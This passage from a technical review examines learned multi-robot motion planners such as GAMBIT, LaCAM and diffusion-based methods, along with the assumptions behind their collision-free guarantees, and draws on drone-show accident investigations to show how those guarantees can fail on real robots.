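| db-LaCAM | Central search over motion primitives | All | Struggled with larger teams, often with very long travel times |
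| D4ORM | Repeated improvement of many candidate trajectories on a graphics processor | All | Struggled with larger teams |
| MMD-XECBS | Central search combined with a learned trajectory generator | Empty, Conveyor | Better than db-LaCAM and D4ORM, but slow to compute |

GAMBIT had the best overall results. Its success rate was high in every scenario, including Conveyor, its travel times were competitive, and it computed complete trajectories for 32 robots in about one second. Jain and colleagues plot success rates and travel times as curves without giving exact figures. If each point represents 32 instances, a measured success rate of about 90% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 76% to 97%, so small differences in success rate are weak evidence that one planner is better than another.

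The gaps in the table also limit the comparison. For robots with momentum, the available RVO program handles only floors without obstacles, so the test doesn't measure how well velocity obstacles work in narrow passages. RVO and EGO-Swarm let each robot decide for itself, whereas GAMBIT's shield has access to every robot's state. The central planners compute the whole journey before any robot moves, which takes longer but reveals dead ends in advance.

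Travel times are also hard to compare. Jain and colleagues average each planner's travel times over the instances it solved, and only where it solved more than half. If a planner fails on the hardest instances, its average excludes them, which can make it look more efficient than it is.

### Up to 1,024 robots

In a larger version of Forest, Jain and colleagues ran 256, 512 and 1,024 robots, again on 32 instances. No other planner solved these instances, so they compared GAMBIT only with its own shield combined with a greedy hand-written ranking. Under the greedy ranking, some robots reached their goals and others stayed stuck, while GAMBIT brought a high share to their goals.

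This measure is more lenient than the one in the smaller tests because it counts individual arrivals. If each of 1,024 robots had a 99.9% chance of arriving, independently of the others, the whole team would arrive in only 36% of runs. The gap between individual and whole-team arrival rates was even larger in grid tests by Vyaltsev and colleagues. In large mazes, plain PIBT brought 98.9% of 131,072 agents to their goals, but about 1,400 agents per run had not arrived by the time limit, and the whole team never did.

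The number of robots is also a poor measure of crowding unless the size of the floor is known. A rough way to compare tests is to treat each robot as a square as wide as itself, like an agent in a grid cell, and compute the share of the floor these squares cover. In three dimensions, the squares become cubes. The GAMBIT figures below assume its usual workspace, 6 metres along each side.

| Test | Robots | Density |
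|---|---|---|
| GAMBIT, flat floor | 32 | 22% |
| GAMBIT, three dimensions | 32 | 2% |
| Shaoul and colleagues, single map | 20 | 5% |
| Veerapaneni and colleagues, grid | 200 | 22% |
| Veerapaneni and colleagues, grid | 400 | 43% |
| Vyaltsev and colleagues, mazes | 1,048,576 | 28% |

The grid figures count only free cells, while the others include floor covered by obstacles, so they slightly understate the crowding. Jain and colleagues don't give the size of the larger Forest floor, so the density with 1,024 robots is unknown.

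A given density of robots is harder to plan for when the robots have momentum, because they also need room to brake. At 2 metres per second, a robot's body and braking path together cover a strip 1.5 metres long. If all 32 robots on GAMBIT's flat floor drove at this speed and their strips did not overlap, the strips would cover two-thirds of the floor.

### Why robots get stuck near obstacles

None of GAMBIT's failures were collisions. Jain and colleagues watched the failed runs and found mainly livelocks, most of them near obstacles. Sometimes a robot had to pass through a narrow gap but the safety margins prevented it, and sometimes it had to drive around an obstacle to reach its goal.

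The policy's limited view may explain the second case. Its map shows obstacles up to about 1.4 metres away, so a robot in front of a long wall can't see where the wall ends. The policy also has no record of where the robot has been. If the robot starts along the wall, turns back towards its goal and returns to the same spot, the policy receives the same information as before.

On grids, agents escape from many such loops if the shield tries their actions in random order. GAMBIT already does this, but randomness helps less when robots have momentum. On a grid, a single unusual choice moves an agent to another cell. A GAMBIT robot at rest must accelerate for half a second and brake for another half to move 50 centimetres, its own width. If the policy gives the necessary direction a probability of 10% in each of the five timesteps of acceleration, the robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking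 it all five times. The real odds will differ because the probabilities change as the robot moves, but to escape, the robot must keep choosing consistently over several timesteps, which rarely happens with random draws.

### Searching over whole-team configurations

A planner can also escape from a loop by remembering what it has already tried. LaCAM, a search algorithm for grids, does this for the whole team at once. A *configuration* is a list of every agent's position, and LaCAM searches for a sequence of configurations that ends with all agents at their goals:

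1. Use PIBT to generate one possible next configuration.
2. If this configuration is new, continue the search from there.
3. If the search returns to a configuration it has already visited, require some agent to move to a particular cell, and have PIBT find moves for the others.
4. If a configuration has no untried successors left, go back to an earlier one.

PIBT can get stuck at a dead end when agent Y is in the last cell and agent X blocks its way out while waiting to enter that cell. In LaCAM, waiting leads to a configuration that the search has already visited, so it tries other moves. Eventually it requires X to back away, which lets Y out.

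LaCAM is *complete*, meaning it finds a solution whenever one exists. This is because there are finitely many configurations and the search never rules one out without trying it. Veerapaneni and colleagues point out that LaCAM stays complete when a learned policy ranks the moves, because the policy changes only the order in which LaCAM tries them. LaCAM therefore restores a guarantee that CS-PIBT alone loses.

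However, the guarantee does not limit how long the search can take. On the 32-by-32 grid that Veerapaneni and colleagues used, 100 agents have about 10²⁹⁴ possible configurations, so LaCAM can succeed in practice only if its early attempts are good. The table shows how often it solved the problem with three different rankings.

| Agents | MAGAT's ranking | Small network's ranking | Ranking by exact distance |
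|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 87% | 99% | 100% |
| 300 | 0% | 89% | 100% |
| 400 | – | 57% | 100% |

With CS-PIBT alone, both networks solved 59% of the problems with 200 agents and none with 300. Adding LaCAM therefore helped a great deal, but LaCAM solved the most problems without a network. Learning was more useful for shortening the paths. When LaCAM ranked moves by distance and used MAGAT only to break ties, paths with 300 agents were 13% shorter than with distance alone, although this combination solved only 72% of the problems.

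LaCAM can also find very poor solutions. When Veerapaneni and colleagues gave it distances that ignored obstacles, it still solved 95% of the problems with 400 agents, but the average path was 907 steps long instead of 49. Exact distances are difficult to compute for robots with momentum, which may be one reason db-LaCAM had such long travel times in GAMBIT's tests.

The search also needs a central computer. According to Veerapaneni and colleagues, no decentralised method for multi-agent path finding was complete as of 2024. The search would have to finish before the robots set off, because moving robots can't go back to an earlier configuration.

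### Repeat-state escape

In September 2026, Vyaltsev and colleagues introduced *repeat-state escape*, a rule for keeping agents from returning to an earlier configuration under CS-PIBT. It keeps a record of past configurations, as LaCAM does, but does not use LaCAM's search. If the assigned moves would recreate an earlier configuration, a central computer goes through the agents in order of priority to find the first unfinished one with another available action. It forbids that agent's assigned move and runs CS-PIBT again. The ban ends once the agents have moved.

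The computer never undoes a move or explores alternatives several steps ahead, so the agents can act immediately, but LaCAM's proof of completeness doesn't apply.

The researchers tested the rule with HMAGAT and two versions of their own policy, DMM, on 1,600 tasks with up to 8,000 agents. For HMAGAT, "random" and "fixed" in the table refer to how agents choose their actions. For DMM, they refer to the tentative choices that agents exchange before acting.

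| Policy | Random, without the rule | Random, with the rule | Fixed, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAGAT | 1,556 | 1,576 | 1,543 |
| DMM, small | 1,593 | 1,592 | 1,593 |
| DMM, large | 1,599 | 1,599 | 1,598 |

The rule helped HMAGAT solve 20 more tasks but made almost no difference to DMM, which rarely got stuck even without it. The rule also didn't replace randomness, since HMAGAT did worst with fixed choices. With the rule in place, the large version of DMM had 7% less total travel time with fixed choices than with random ones, but the two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the fixed choices may not be the reason. No test used fixed choices without the rule.

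Vyaltsev and colleagues ran search-based planners on the same tasks, with a limit of ten minutes per task. LG-LaCAM, which builds on LaCAM, solved 1,569. Its solutions were usually about as good as the best found by any tested method, but its solution cost averaged 21% above the best, largely because of very long solutions in mazes, rooms and narrow corridors. The large version of DMM averaged only 1.8% above the best. A good policy can therefore outperform a time-limited search, even if the policy has no guarantee.

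Repeat-state escape would need changes before it could help a team like GAMBIT's. Moving robots almost never return to exactly the same positions and speeds, so the computer would have to treat similar configurations as equal. If the matching were too loose, it would forbid slow but useful manoeuvres. The method also compares the configuration of the whole team, so it may not detect two robots caught in a loop while hundreds of others are still travelling. Nor can it help a robot whose only certified action is its backup, because there is no other action to forbid.

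### Guarantees of arrival on graphs and in open space

On graphs, PIBT is guaranteed to bring every agent to its goal at least once if every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop, and LaCAM is guaranteed to find a plan that puts all agents at their goals at the same time, if one exists. Neither guarantee applies directly to robots with momentum.

PIBT's proof requires that the agent with the highest priority can always move one cell closer to its goal. This fails in the aisle example, where robot A can have the highest priority and still be unable to enter. Even without traffic, a robot can make less and less progress in each timestep and never arrive, whereas on a grid every step forward covers a whole cell. The proof also requires that an agent's priority rises while it waits and that the agent ranks moves by distance to its goal. GAMBIT's published procedure has no rule for raising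 priorities, and the policy ranks the moves.

LaCAM's proof requires a finite number of configurations, but positions and velocities are continuous. An engineer can approximate the space with a *roadmap*, a graph of selected positions and connections, and run a grid-style planner on it. *CTRMs* (Okumura, Yonetani and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach and a model trained to build roadmaps suited to teams. A complete search on a roadmap finds only solutions that the roadmap contains. If the roadmap omits the one position where a robot could step aside, the search correctly reports that the roadmap has no solution, even though the robots could use that position on the real floor to solve the problem.

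Robots may also be unable to follow paths planned on a graph. *Discrete-Guided Diffusion for Scalable and Safe Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (Liang, Koenig and Fioretto, 2026) points out that a planner still has to fit the graph into the real space and time each movement so that the robots can keep up. A coarse grid leads to unrealistic movements, and a fine one makes the search much slower.

Some planners work directly in continuous space, treating the team as one large robot and growing a tree or network of randomly sampled joint states. Many are *probabilistically complete*, meaning their chance of finding an existing solution approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. This guarantee is weaker than LaCAM's because they can never establish that no solution exists. Shaoul and colleagues note that these methods scale poorly with the number of robots. With two position and two velocity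 variables per robot, a team of eight has 32 variables, and a team of 1,024 has 4,096.

### Planning with diffusion models

Other learned planners try to avoid collisions while they generate whole trajectories. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise that has been added to example trajectories. To plan, it starts from a random trajectory and removes noise in small steps, while a penalty steers the result away from obstacles.

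One model can generate the trajectories of all robots together, but this works only for small teams. Shaoul and colleagues tested a joint model on an empty map. It solved every problem with three robots, 62% with six and none with nine. Their own method, MMD, instead uses a model trained on single robots and coordinates them with *conflict-based search*:

1. Generate a trajectory for each robot as if it were alone.
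2. Find a point where two robots collide.
3. Create two versions of the plan. In each, penalise one of the two robots for being near that point at that time, and generate its trajectory again.
4. Continue with the version that has the fewest collisions, until one has none.

The penalty doesn't strictly prevent collisions, but the planner checks every plan and returns it only if it has none. If the planner runs out of time before finding such a plan, it returns nothing and the robots stay parked. They are safe but, as in a deadlock, make no progress.

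MMD-XECBS, the fastest version, also penalises robots for approaching other robots' current trajectories. It replans by adding a little noise to the old trajectory instead of starting from scratch. The table shows its success rate over ten trials per setting and the average time for successful plans. The time limit was 60 seconds, and all its failures were timeouts.

| Robots | Highways map | Conveyor map | Drop-Region map |
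|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100%, 13 s | 100%, 15 s | 100%, 13 s |
| 15 | 100%, 24 s | 90%, 38 s | 100%, 36 s |
| 20 | 100%, 46 s | 0% | 0% |

GAMBIT's one-minute limit is therefore roughly where MMD begins to fail, and MMD might solve more instances with more time. MMD's main purpose is to make robots move as they do in the examples. On the Highways map, for instance, they should move counter-clockwise around a central block, and most of MMD's trajectories did. GAMBIT's tests measured arrival and travel time, not whether robots moved as in the examples.

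Liang and colleagues developed Discrete-Guided Diffusion (DGD), which reduces the congestion that limits MMD. DGD first solves a simplified version of the problem on a grid. It divides the obstacle-free floor into regions and uses the grid solution to decide when each robot enters and leaves each region. A diffusion model then generates the movements within each region, and a repair step corrects remaining collisions. The table compares the two methods with 18 robots, on 25 instances per map with a 15-minute limit.

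| Map | MMD | DGD |
|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles | 96%, 86 s | 96%, 66 s |
| Many obstacles | 8%, 87 s | 76%, 48 s |
| Rooms | 0% | 100%, 219 s |
| Shelves | 0% | 84%, 325 s |

The grid solution thus helps most where robots have to take turns in narrow passages. DGD also planned for 100 robots among 104 obstacles. But it plans each region separately, and two robots on opposite sides of a boundary can be close enough to touch. Liang and colleagues suggest that future work account for interactions between neighbouring regions.

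Amazon engineers Kumar, Predeck and colleagues report a much faster alternative in *Real-Time Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Safe-Interval Search and Learning-Guided Repair*. Their method plans for one robot at a time on a grid. If the robots still block one another, a learned model chooses three of them to replan. This usually takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, and at most a few seconds in very crowded spaces. But part of the speed comes from an easier problem, in which robots can change velocity instantly and leave the grid soon after they arrive.

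The diffusion planners also handle momentum poorly. DGD limits the robots' speed but not their acceleration, and MMD only encourages smooth movement through a penalty. Real robots may therefore be unable to follow the plans exactly and would still need a shield. GAMBIT's shield works with any ranking of primitives, so a diffusion plan could be used to rank them. Jain and colleagues propose the reverse, where a search planner uses GAMBIT's learned ranking to look further ahead and avoid livelocks.

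## What the collision-free guarantee assumes about real robots

None of the failures in Jain and colleagues' simulations were collisions, but simulated robots move exactly as the equations predict. The theorem that GAMBIT's robots never collide depends on six conditions:

1. Every robot starts at rest, clear of obstacles and other robots.
2. Every robot moves exactly like a double integrator.
3. The shield has the exact position and velocity of every robot, and the exact position of every obstacle.
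4. Everything that moves on the floor is a robot that executes the commands the shield assigns to it.
5. The shield finishes each computation before the robots need their next commands.
6. Every robot can brake as hard as its backup trajectory requires, and can then stay where it is.

Any of these can fail on a real floor.

### A safe start

A shield that starts while the robots are at rest has a first set of jointly collision-free backups, but one that restarts while they are moving does not. It can measure the robots' states, compute how each would brake, and check these braking paths against one another. If the paths are collision-free, they can serve as the first backups; otherwise, the shield has none. Engineers can avoid this problem by storing each robot's backup on the robot. If the central computer fails, the robots then brake to rest on their own, and the shield can restart once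 they have stopped.

The robots also need the same plan and map as the computer. This condition was not met at a drone show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. The drones had no runtime shield and followed paths planned in advance. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the operator had not sent the file with the final flight paths to the fleet of about 500 drones. The show's position was also rotated by 7 degrees, which would move a point 50 metres from the centre by about 6 metres. Drones collided and fell, and one seriously injured a child.

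The pilot let the remaining drones finish the show because he judged that to be the safest option, given the steps involved in pausing it and the paths the drones were on. The drones could pause, but he didn't have a stop that he knew to be safe from their current positions. A backup trajectory provides such a stop. These findings are preliminary.

### Between two timesteps

Even if all six conditions hold, a gap remains. Jain and colleagues' statement of the task requires the centres of two robots to be more than 50 centimetres apart at every timestep, but it does not mention the time in between. Suppose two robots pass each other in opposite directions, each at 2.2 metres per second. In a tenth of a second, their relative position changes by 44 centimetres. If they are 50 centimetres apart at one timestep and again at the next, their distance halfway between the two is

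√(0.50² − 0.22²) ≈ 0.45 m

The robots overlap by 5 centimetres between the two timesteps, although they are only just touching at each one. A single robot at this speed can likewise clip the corner of a block by about 2.5 centimetres.

A margin closes the gap. Let D be the distance the robots must keep at all times, D' the distance the shield requires at each timestep, and w their highest relative speed. Between two timesteps, the relative position moves by at most w·Δt, so its closest point to a collision is at most half that length from the nearer timestep. By Pythagoras, the shield needs

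D' = √( D² + (w·Δt/2)² )

With D = 0.5 metres and w = 4.4 metres per second, D' is 0.546 metres, so a margin of 4.6 centimetres is enough if the robots hold their velocities. If they accelerate, their relative path curves, and a constant relative acceleration b moves it away from a straight line by at most b·Δt²/8. This is 5 millimetres if both robots accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in opposite directions, and adding it to D raises the margin to 5.1 centimetres. The robots also need a speed limit, because the margin depends on w and GAMBIT's primitives limit only acceleration.

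The margin shrinks quickly if the shield checks more often. With ten checks per timestep, half a millimetre is enough. GAMBIT's program may already do something like this. Jain and colleagues mention safety margins that keep robots out of narrow gaps, but don't say how large the margins are.

For double integrators, a shield can also cover every moment exactly. Vinod, Safaoui and colleagues (2022), in *Safe multi-agent motion planning via filtered reinforcement learning*, describe a filter that changes a learned controller's commands as little as possible. For linear motion models in general, it guarantees safety only at sampled instants, which were 0.01 seconds apart in their tests. For double integrators, they found a condition without samples. Suppose a robot is at distance α from a line it must not cross and approaches it at speed β. An acceleration u towards the line, held constant,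 keeps the robot on its own side until time T if

u ≤ 2·( α/τ² − β/τ ) for every τ between 0 and T

The right-hand side is smallest at τ = 2α/β, where it equals −β²/(2α). This is the braking that stops the robot exactly at the line. If 2α/β is less than T, a single inequality replaces all the samples. With T at 2 seconds, as in the tests, the sampled version needs 200 times as many constraints.

Unlike GAMBIT's theorem, this guarantee assumes that the filter finds a command at every timestep. In the simulations, the filter always found one from all 500 random starting positions, and no robots collided, but 19% of the runs ended in deadlock.

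### When the answer comes late

GAMBIT's robots need new commands every 100 milliseconds. Jain and colleagues report a computing time of less than 100 milliseconds per timestep for 512 robots, but up to a few hundred milliseconds for more than a thousand. A simulation can be paused until the commands are ready, but real robots keep moving. On the same computer, commands for a real team of 1,024 robots would therefore arrive late. Commands for a team of 512 might also be late, because measuring positions and sending commands take additional time. The first theorem guarantees an answer only in finite time, which could be longer than 100 milliseconds.

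If the shield's answer is late, every robot has to follow its backup, which is safe as long as they all do. If one robot executes a new command while its neighbour still follows its backup, they may collide, because the shield checked the new command against the neighbour's new command. The robots also can't use the late answer at the next timestep, because the shield computed it for positions they have since left.

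The shield can gain time by planning ahead. It already has the commands the robots are executing, so it can predict their next state and start computing from there, which gives it the full tenth of a second. If it needs 0.3 seconds, it can predict where the robots will be after following their backups for that long, but they have to brake while they wait. A robot starting from rest accelerates to 0.2 metres per second in one timestep, stops in the next, and waits for a third. It covers 2 centimetres every 0.3 seconds, or about 7 centimetres per second.

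A longer timestep would let the robots keep moving but would make their stopping trajectories longer. With a timestep of 0.3 seconds, a robot that coasts at 2 metres per second and then brakes needs 1.6 metres to stop instead of 1.2. The sampling gap would also be much worse, because two robots approaching each other at 2.2 metres per second each could drive through each other between checks. The shield would therefore have to check intermediate positions.

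Alternatively, the shield could stop computing at the deadline. The proof of the first theorem shows that the new stopping trajectories and the remaining backups are jointly collision-free whenever the shield has finished with one robot and not yet started on the next. The shield could therefore discard any unfinished request, keep the actions it has fixed, and assign backups to the other robots. This works only if the procedure handles failed requests correctly, which the published version does not always do. The order of the robots should also change between timesteps, or the same robots will brake every time.

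### Eight drones in an arena

Jain and colleagues also tested GAMBIT on real robots. Eight multirotor drones swapped places in an arena with obstacles, while GAMBIT planned their motion ten times a second. The drones reached 2.2 metres per second and did not collide. A motion-capture system measured their positions with cameras around the arena.

The flight shows that GAMBIT can plan for eight robots in real time, and that real drones can follow its commands well enough at this speed. But one flight is weak evidence that collisions are rare. Even if half of all such flights ended in a collision, a single flight would have a 50% chance of avoiding one. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in a hundred ends in a collision, the researchers would need 299 flights in a row without any. They also don't report how far the drones strayed from their planned paths or how often the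 shield used a backup, which would indicate how close the drones came to colliding.

Vinod and colleagues flew six small drones in a 3 by 3 metre space under similar conditions, with motion capture and ten commands per second. Computing the policy and filter together always took less than 0.1 seconds. Neither flight tested robots that have to find their own positions or cope with wind.

### Robots that stray from the plan

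The simplest way to allow for inexact motion is to add a safety margin. Suppose every robot stays within 5 centimetres of its planned position. Two robots can then be 10 centimetres closer than planned, so the shield must require 60 centimetres between their centres instead of 50, and 5 extra centimetres around obstacles. A robot 50 centimetres wide can no longer go through a 55-centimetre gap, and two robots need an aisle 1.2 metres wide to pass each other instead of 1 metre. If each robot counts as a square as wide as the required separation, 32 robots fill 32% of GAMBIT's floor instead of 22%.

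A fixed margin works only if the robot's position error stays within it. A steady push of 0.2 metres per second squared moves a robot by just 1 millimetre in one timestep, but by 10 centimetres during a stop that takes a second. The robot therefore needs a controller that steers it back to its stored path. Steering back takes acceleration, and a robot braking at full strength has none left for this, so the backup must brake more gently than the robot can. If the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared but the backup uses only 1.6, a stop from 2 metres per second takes 1.25 metres instead of 1.

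This reserve also protects against weaker braking than planned. Suppose the shield's calculations use a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, but worn tyres allow only 1.8. A robot moving at 2 metres per second then travels 11 centimetres further than planned before it stops. Two such robots driving towards each other end up 22 centimetres closer together than planned.

*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) builds such margins into gatekeeper. It surrounds each planned path with a *tube*, a region that the robot provably can't leave as long as disturbances stay below a known limit and unknown properties, such as air drag, stay within known ranges. The planner keeps the whole tube inside the safe region and reserves part of the robot's control range for the controller that keeps the robot in the tube. The backup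 trajectory also has a tube.

A tube that covers the worst case can be very wide and make the robot overcautious, so the method looks for detours that would reveal more about the unknown properties. The robot takes a detour only if the detour's tube is safe, the detour leads back to the backup trajectory, and the whole mission stays within a fixed limit on time or energy. The robot can then narrow the ranges for the unknown properties, which makes later tubes narrower. Naveed and colleagues tested this only in simulations of a quadrotor, and they assume the robot measures its state perfectly.

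When disturbances exceed the assumed limit, the fallback can fail along with the plan. This happened at a drone show in Melbourne on 14 July 2023. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the final report of Australia's transport safety investigator, describes a fleet in which each drone followed its own list of timed positions, with a minimum separation of about 1.5 metres. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another. The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second, and the wind in the show area was more than twice that. The drones could not stay in position and began to collide.

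The pilot ordered the drones to hold position, but they could not do so in this wind. The ground computer lost contact with almost 400 drones, and 427 of the 500 fell into the harbour. Again, no shield was checking for collisions, so the accident is not evidence against shields. It does show that a backup must itself be checked for safety under the conditions that make it necessary.

The ground computer gave some warning of the failure by listing 45 drones as out of position within about 15 seconds of the first launch, more than a minute before the order to hold reached the swarm. It also displayed the wind speed, but the pilot did not know about this display and the software had no alarm for excessive wind. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add one. A shield would need a similar monitor that stops the robots while their backup trajectories still work.

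### Learned models and small probabilities

Engineers can't always write down how a robot moves. The shield that Goodall and Belardinelli tested on a hopping robot learns the robot's motion from data, using a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. To check an action, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the robot took it and then switched to its backup controller. Around each predicted state, it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. It accepts the action only if all the ellipsoids lie within the safe states and the last one lies within the terminal safe set. Engineers still have to supply the backup controller and the terminal safe set.

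If each check can fail with probability ε, the probability of at least one failure in T checks can be as high as T·ε. In the hopping test, ε was 1 in 10,000 and a run lasted 1,000 timesteps, so the theory guaranteed only a 90% chance of a safe run, although no run was unsafe in practice. Larger teams make more checks, so T·ε grows faster. If eight robots each make ten checks per second with ε at 1 in 100,000, T·ε reaches 100% after 21 minutes, and the theory no longer guarantees any chance of a safe run.

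To keep the total chance of a failure below 1% over an eight-hour shift, each check may fail only about four times in a billion. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the ellipsoids would need to be only about a third wider. But the guarantee would then depend on that distribution being accurate for extremely rare errors, which no realistic amount of testing could confirm. Goodall and Belardinelli found that errors were roughly normal in most of their tests, but this doesn't show that the distribution is accurate for errors this rare.

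The guarantee also requires the model to estimate its own uncertainty correctly. Early in training it did not, and robots broke the safety limits. By the end of training, robots stayed within the limits in all ten simulated tasks, each with a single robot.

Allowing the same small risk at every timestep is also wasteful, because a robot can't carry unused risk forward to later steps. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that some waste of this kind is unavoidable. A robot that enters one of two corridors with equal probability can illustrate their proof. In each corridor, it can take a safe action or one that always leads to a crash, and the rule allows a crash probability of 50%. A policy that crashes only in the left corridor satisfies the rule, and so does one that crashes only in the right corridor. A shield that never interferes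 with either policy has to allow the dangerous action in both corridors, so it also allows a policy that always crashes.

Standard probabilistic shields don't guarantee that a robot's total risk stays within the permitted limit. They block an action if it is too much riskier than the safest one available, but several actions can each pass this test and still exceed the limit together. Heck and colleagues build shields that take into account what the robot has done so far. These shields keep the total risk within the limit and allow more actions as they process more recorded behaviour, but they can need large amounts of it. They also need a model with known probabilities and, like shields computed from temporal logic, a finite number of states.

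### Wrong positions and hidden obstacles

A position error has the same effect as a tracking error, so the same kind of margin covers it. Speed errors also matter, because a robot that moves at 2.1 metres per second when its sensors report 2.0 needs 10 centimetres more than planned to stop.

Position measurements can also deteriorate suddenly. The ATSB is investigating the loss of 89 drones during a show at Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026. In a statement quoted in Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*, the operator said that an anomaly had made positions less accurate and that drones had responded with failsafe landings. It also said that none had left the show's safety boundary. Landing is a reasonable backup for a drone with a poor position estimate because it requires less accuracy than flying in formation. But a landing drone may hit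 another one below it, and over water it is likely to be lost.

A robot can hit an obstacle if it detects it too late. GAMBIT's policy has a map that reaches about 1.4 metres in each direction, while the theorem assumes that the shield has the whole map. If the shield had only the policy's map, a robot moving at 2.2 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared could not stop within it, because it would need 1.21 metres to brake plus 25 centimetres for its own radius, or 1.46 metres in total.

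A long sensing range is not enough if the sensor points the wrong way. In *SEAMLiS*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied drones exploring an unknown space, each with a sensor that covers 70 degrees and reaches 4.5 metres. The drones fly at up to 1.5 metres per second and can stop within 56 centimetres. To map the space quickly, they turn their sensors towards the largest unseen area, so they may fly sideways into space they haven't observed.

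SEAMLiS is a shield that prevents this. It finds the point where the planned path leaves the observed space, and requires

d − d_brake − (v_max/ω_max)·Δθ ≥ 0

Here d is the distance to that point along the path, d_brake is the braking distance from top speed v_max, Δθ is the angle by which the point lies outside the sensor's view, and ω_max is the drone's maximum turn rate. If the drone can turn at 60 degrees per second and the point is 60 degrees out of view, the turn takes one second. The drone may fly 1.5 metres in that time, so it must begin to turn at least 2.06 metres before the point. Gatekeeper determines when the sensor may point away from the direction of flight, and a barrier filter keeps the drone clear of the obstacles that the sensor detects.

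Kim and colleagues compared SEAMLiS with three simpler ways of pointing the sensor, in 100 simulated trials per setting. When the sensor turned at a constant rate, no team of two or three drones explored the space in time without a collision. For SEAMLiS and the other two methods, the table shows the collision rate and successful teams' average exploration time.

| Drones | Sensor faces unseen areas | Sensor faces direction of flight | SEAMLiS |
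|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 108.6 s | 0%, never finished in time | 0%, 140.2 s |
| 2 | 47%, 58.5 s | 0%, never finished in time | 0%, 59.6 s |
| 3 | 100% | 0%, never finished in time | 0%, 48.5 s |

Safety added 29% to a single drone's time. With another method of assigning goals, three drones using SEAMLiS took 13% longer than three whose sensors always faced unseen areas, but the latter had collisions in 41% of trials. Larger teams probably had more collisions because each drone also received goals that other drones had discovered, which could lie well beyond what it had seen itself.

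In the three-drone tests in the table, each SEAMLiS drone still overlapped unobserved space about four times per trial. In some trials, the drones may therefore have avoided collisions partly by luck. The safety proof also assumes that the barrier filter always finds a command and that hidden obstacles don't move.

### People and broken robots

GAMBIT's shield coordinates robots that all follow its commands. A parked robot is permanently safe among them, but a person, whom the shield does not control, can still walk into it. In that case, the shield can guarantee at most that the robot has stopped by the time the person reaches it.

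A robot needs a lot of space to stop before an approaching person reaches it. A robot driving at 2 metres per second takes one second and one metre to stop. A person walking steadily towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time, so the robot has to start braking when they are 2.5 metres apart. For someone running at 3 metres per second, the distance is 4 metres. If the shield can't predict which way a person will walk, it must treat them as a disc that grows until the robot has stopped. After one second at walking speed, the disc covers a fifth of GAMBIT's floor, even without counting the width of the person or the robot. A forecast of the person's path would free much of this space, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the forecast.

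Blind corners make this harder still. If a robot first detects a stationary obstacle 1 metre ahead, it can stop in time from 2 metres per second. If a person steps out at that distance and walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second, the robot can stop in time only from 1 metre per second or less. Robots that share a floor with people would have to slow down near every shelf that could hide someone.

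A broken robot can be dangerous even if it stops. Suppose robot A follows robot B at 1 metre per second, with their centres 55 centimetres apart, and B's wheels lock. B stops instantly, but A needs 25 centimetres to stop, so it hits B. To be safe against such failures, A would have to keep its centre more than 75 centimetres behind B's. Nagai and Okumura's ban on entering a cell while another vehicle is leaving it protects against a similar breakdown on a grid.

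### Vehicles that cannot stop for good

Some vehicles can't use braking as a backup. Kim and colleagues' filter for teams of different kinds of robots assumes that every robot's backup brings it to rest in finite time, which excludes fixed-wing aircraft. These aircraft can circle instead, as in R3R. Jain and colleagues leave extending GAMBIT beyond double integrators to future work.

Multirotor drones can stop in mid-air, but not for long. According to the ATSB, the model that flew in Melbourne can hover for at most about 26 minutes on a full battery. A team that falls back on hovering therefore needs a second backup, a collision-free way for every drone to land before its battery runs out. The shield would have to reserve landing spots and the paths to them while the drones are still flying, and count a drone as permanently safe only once it has landed.
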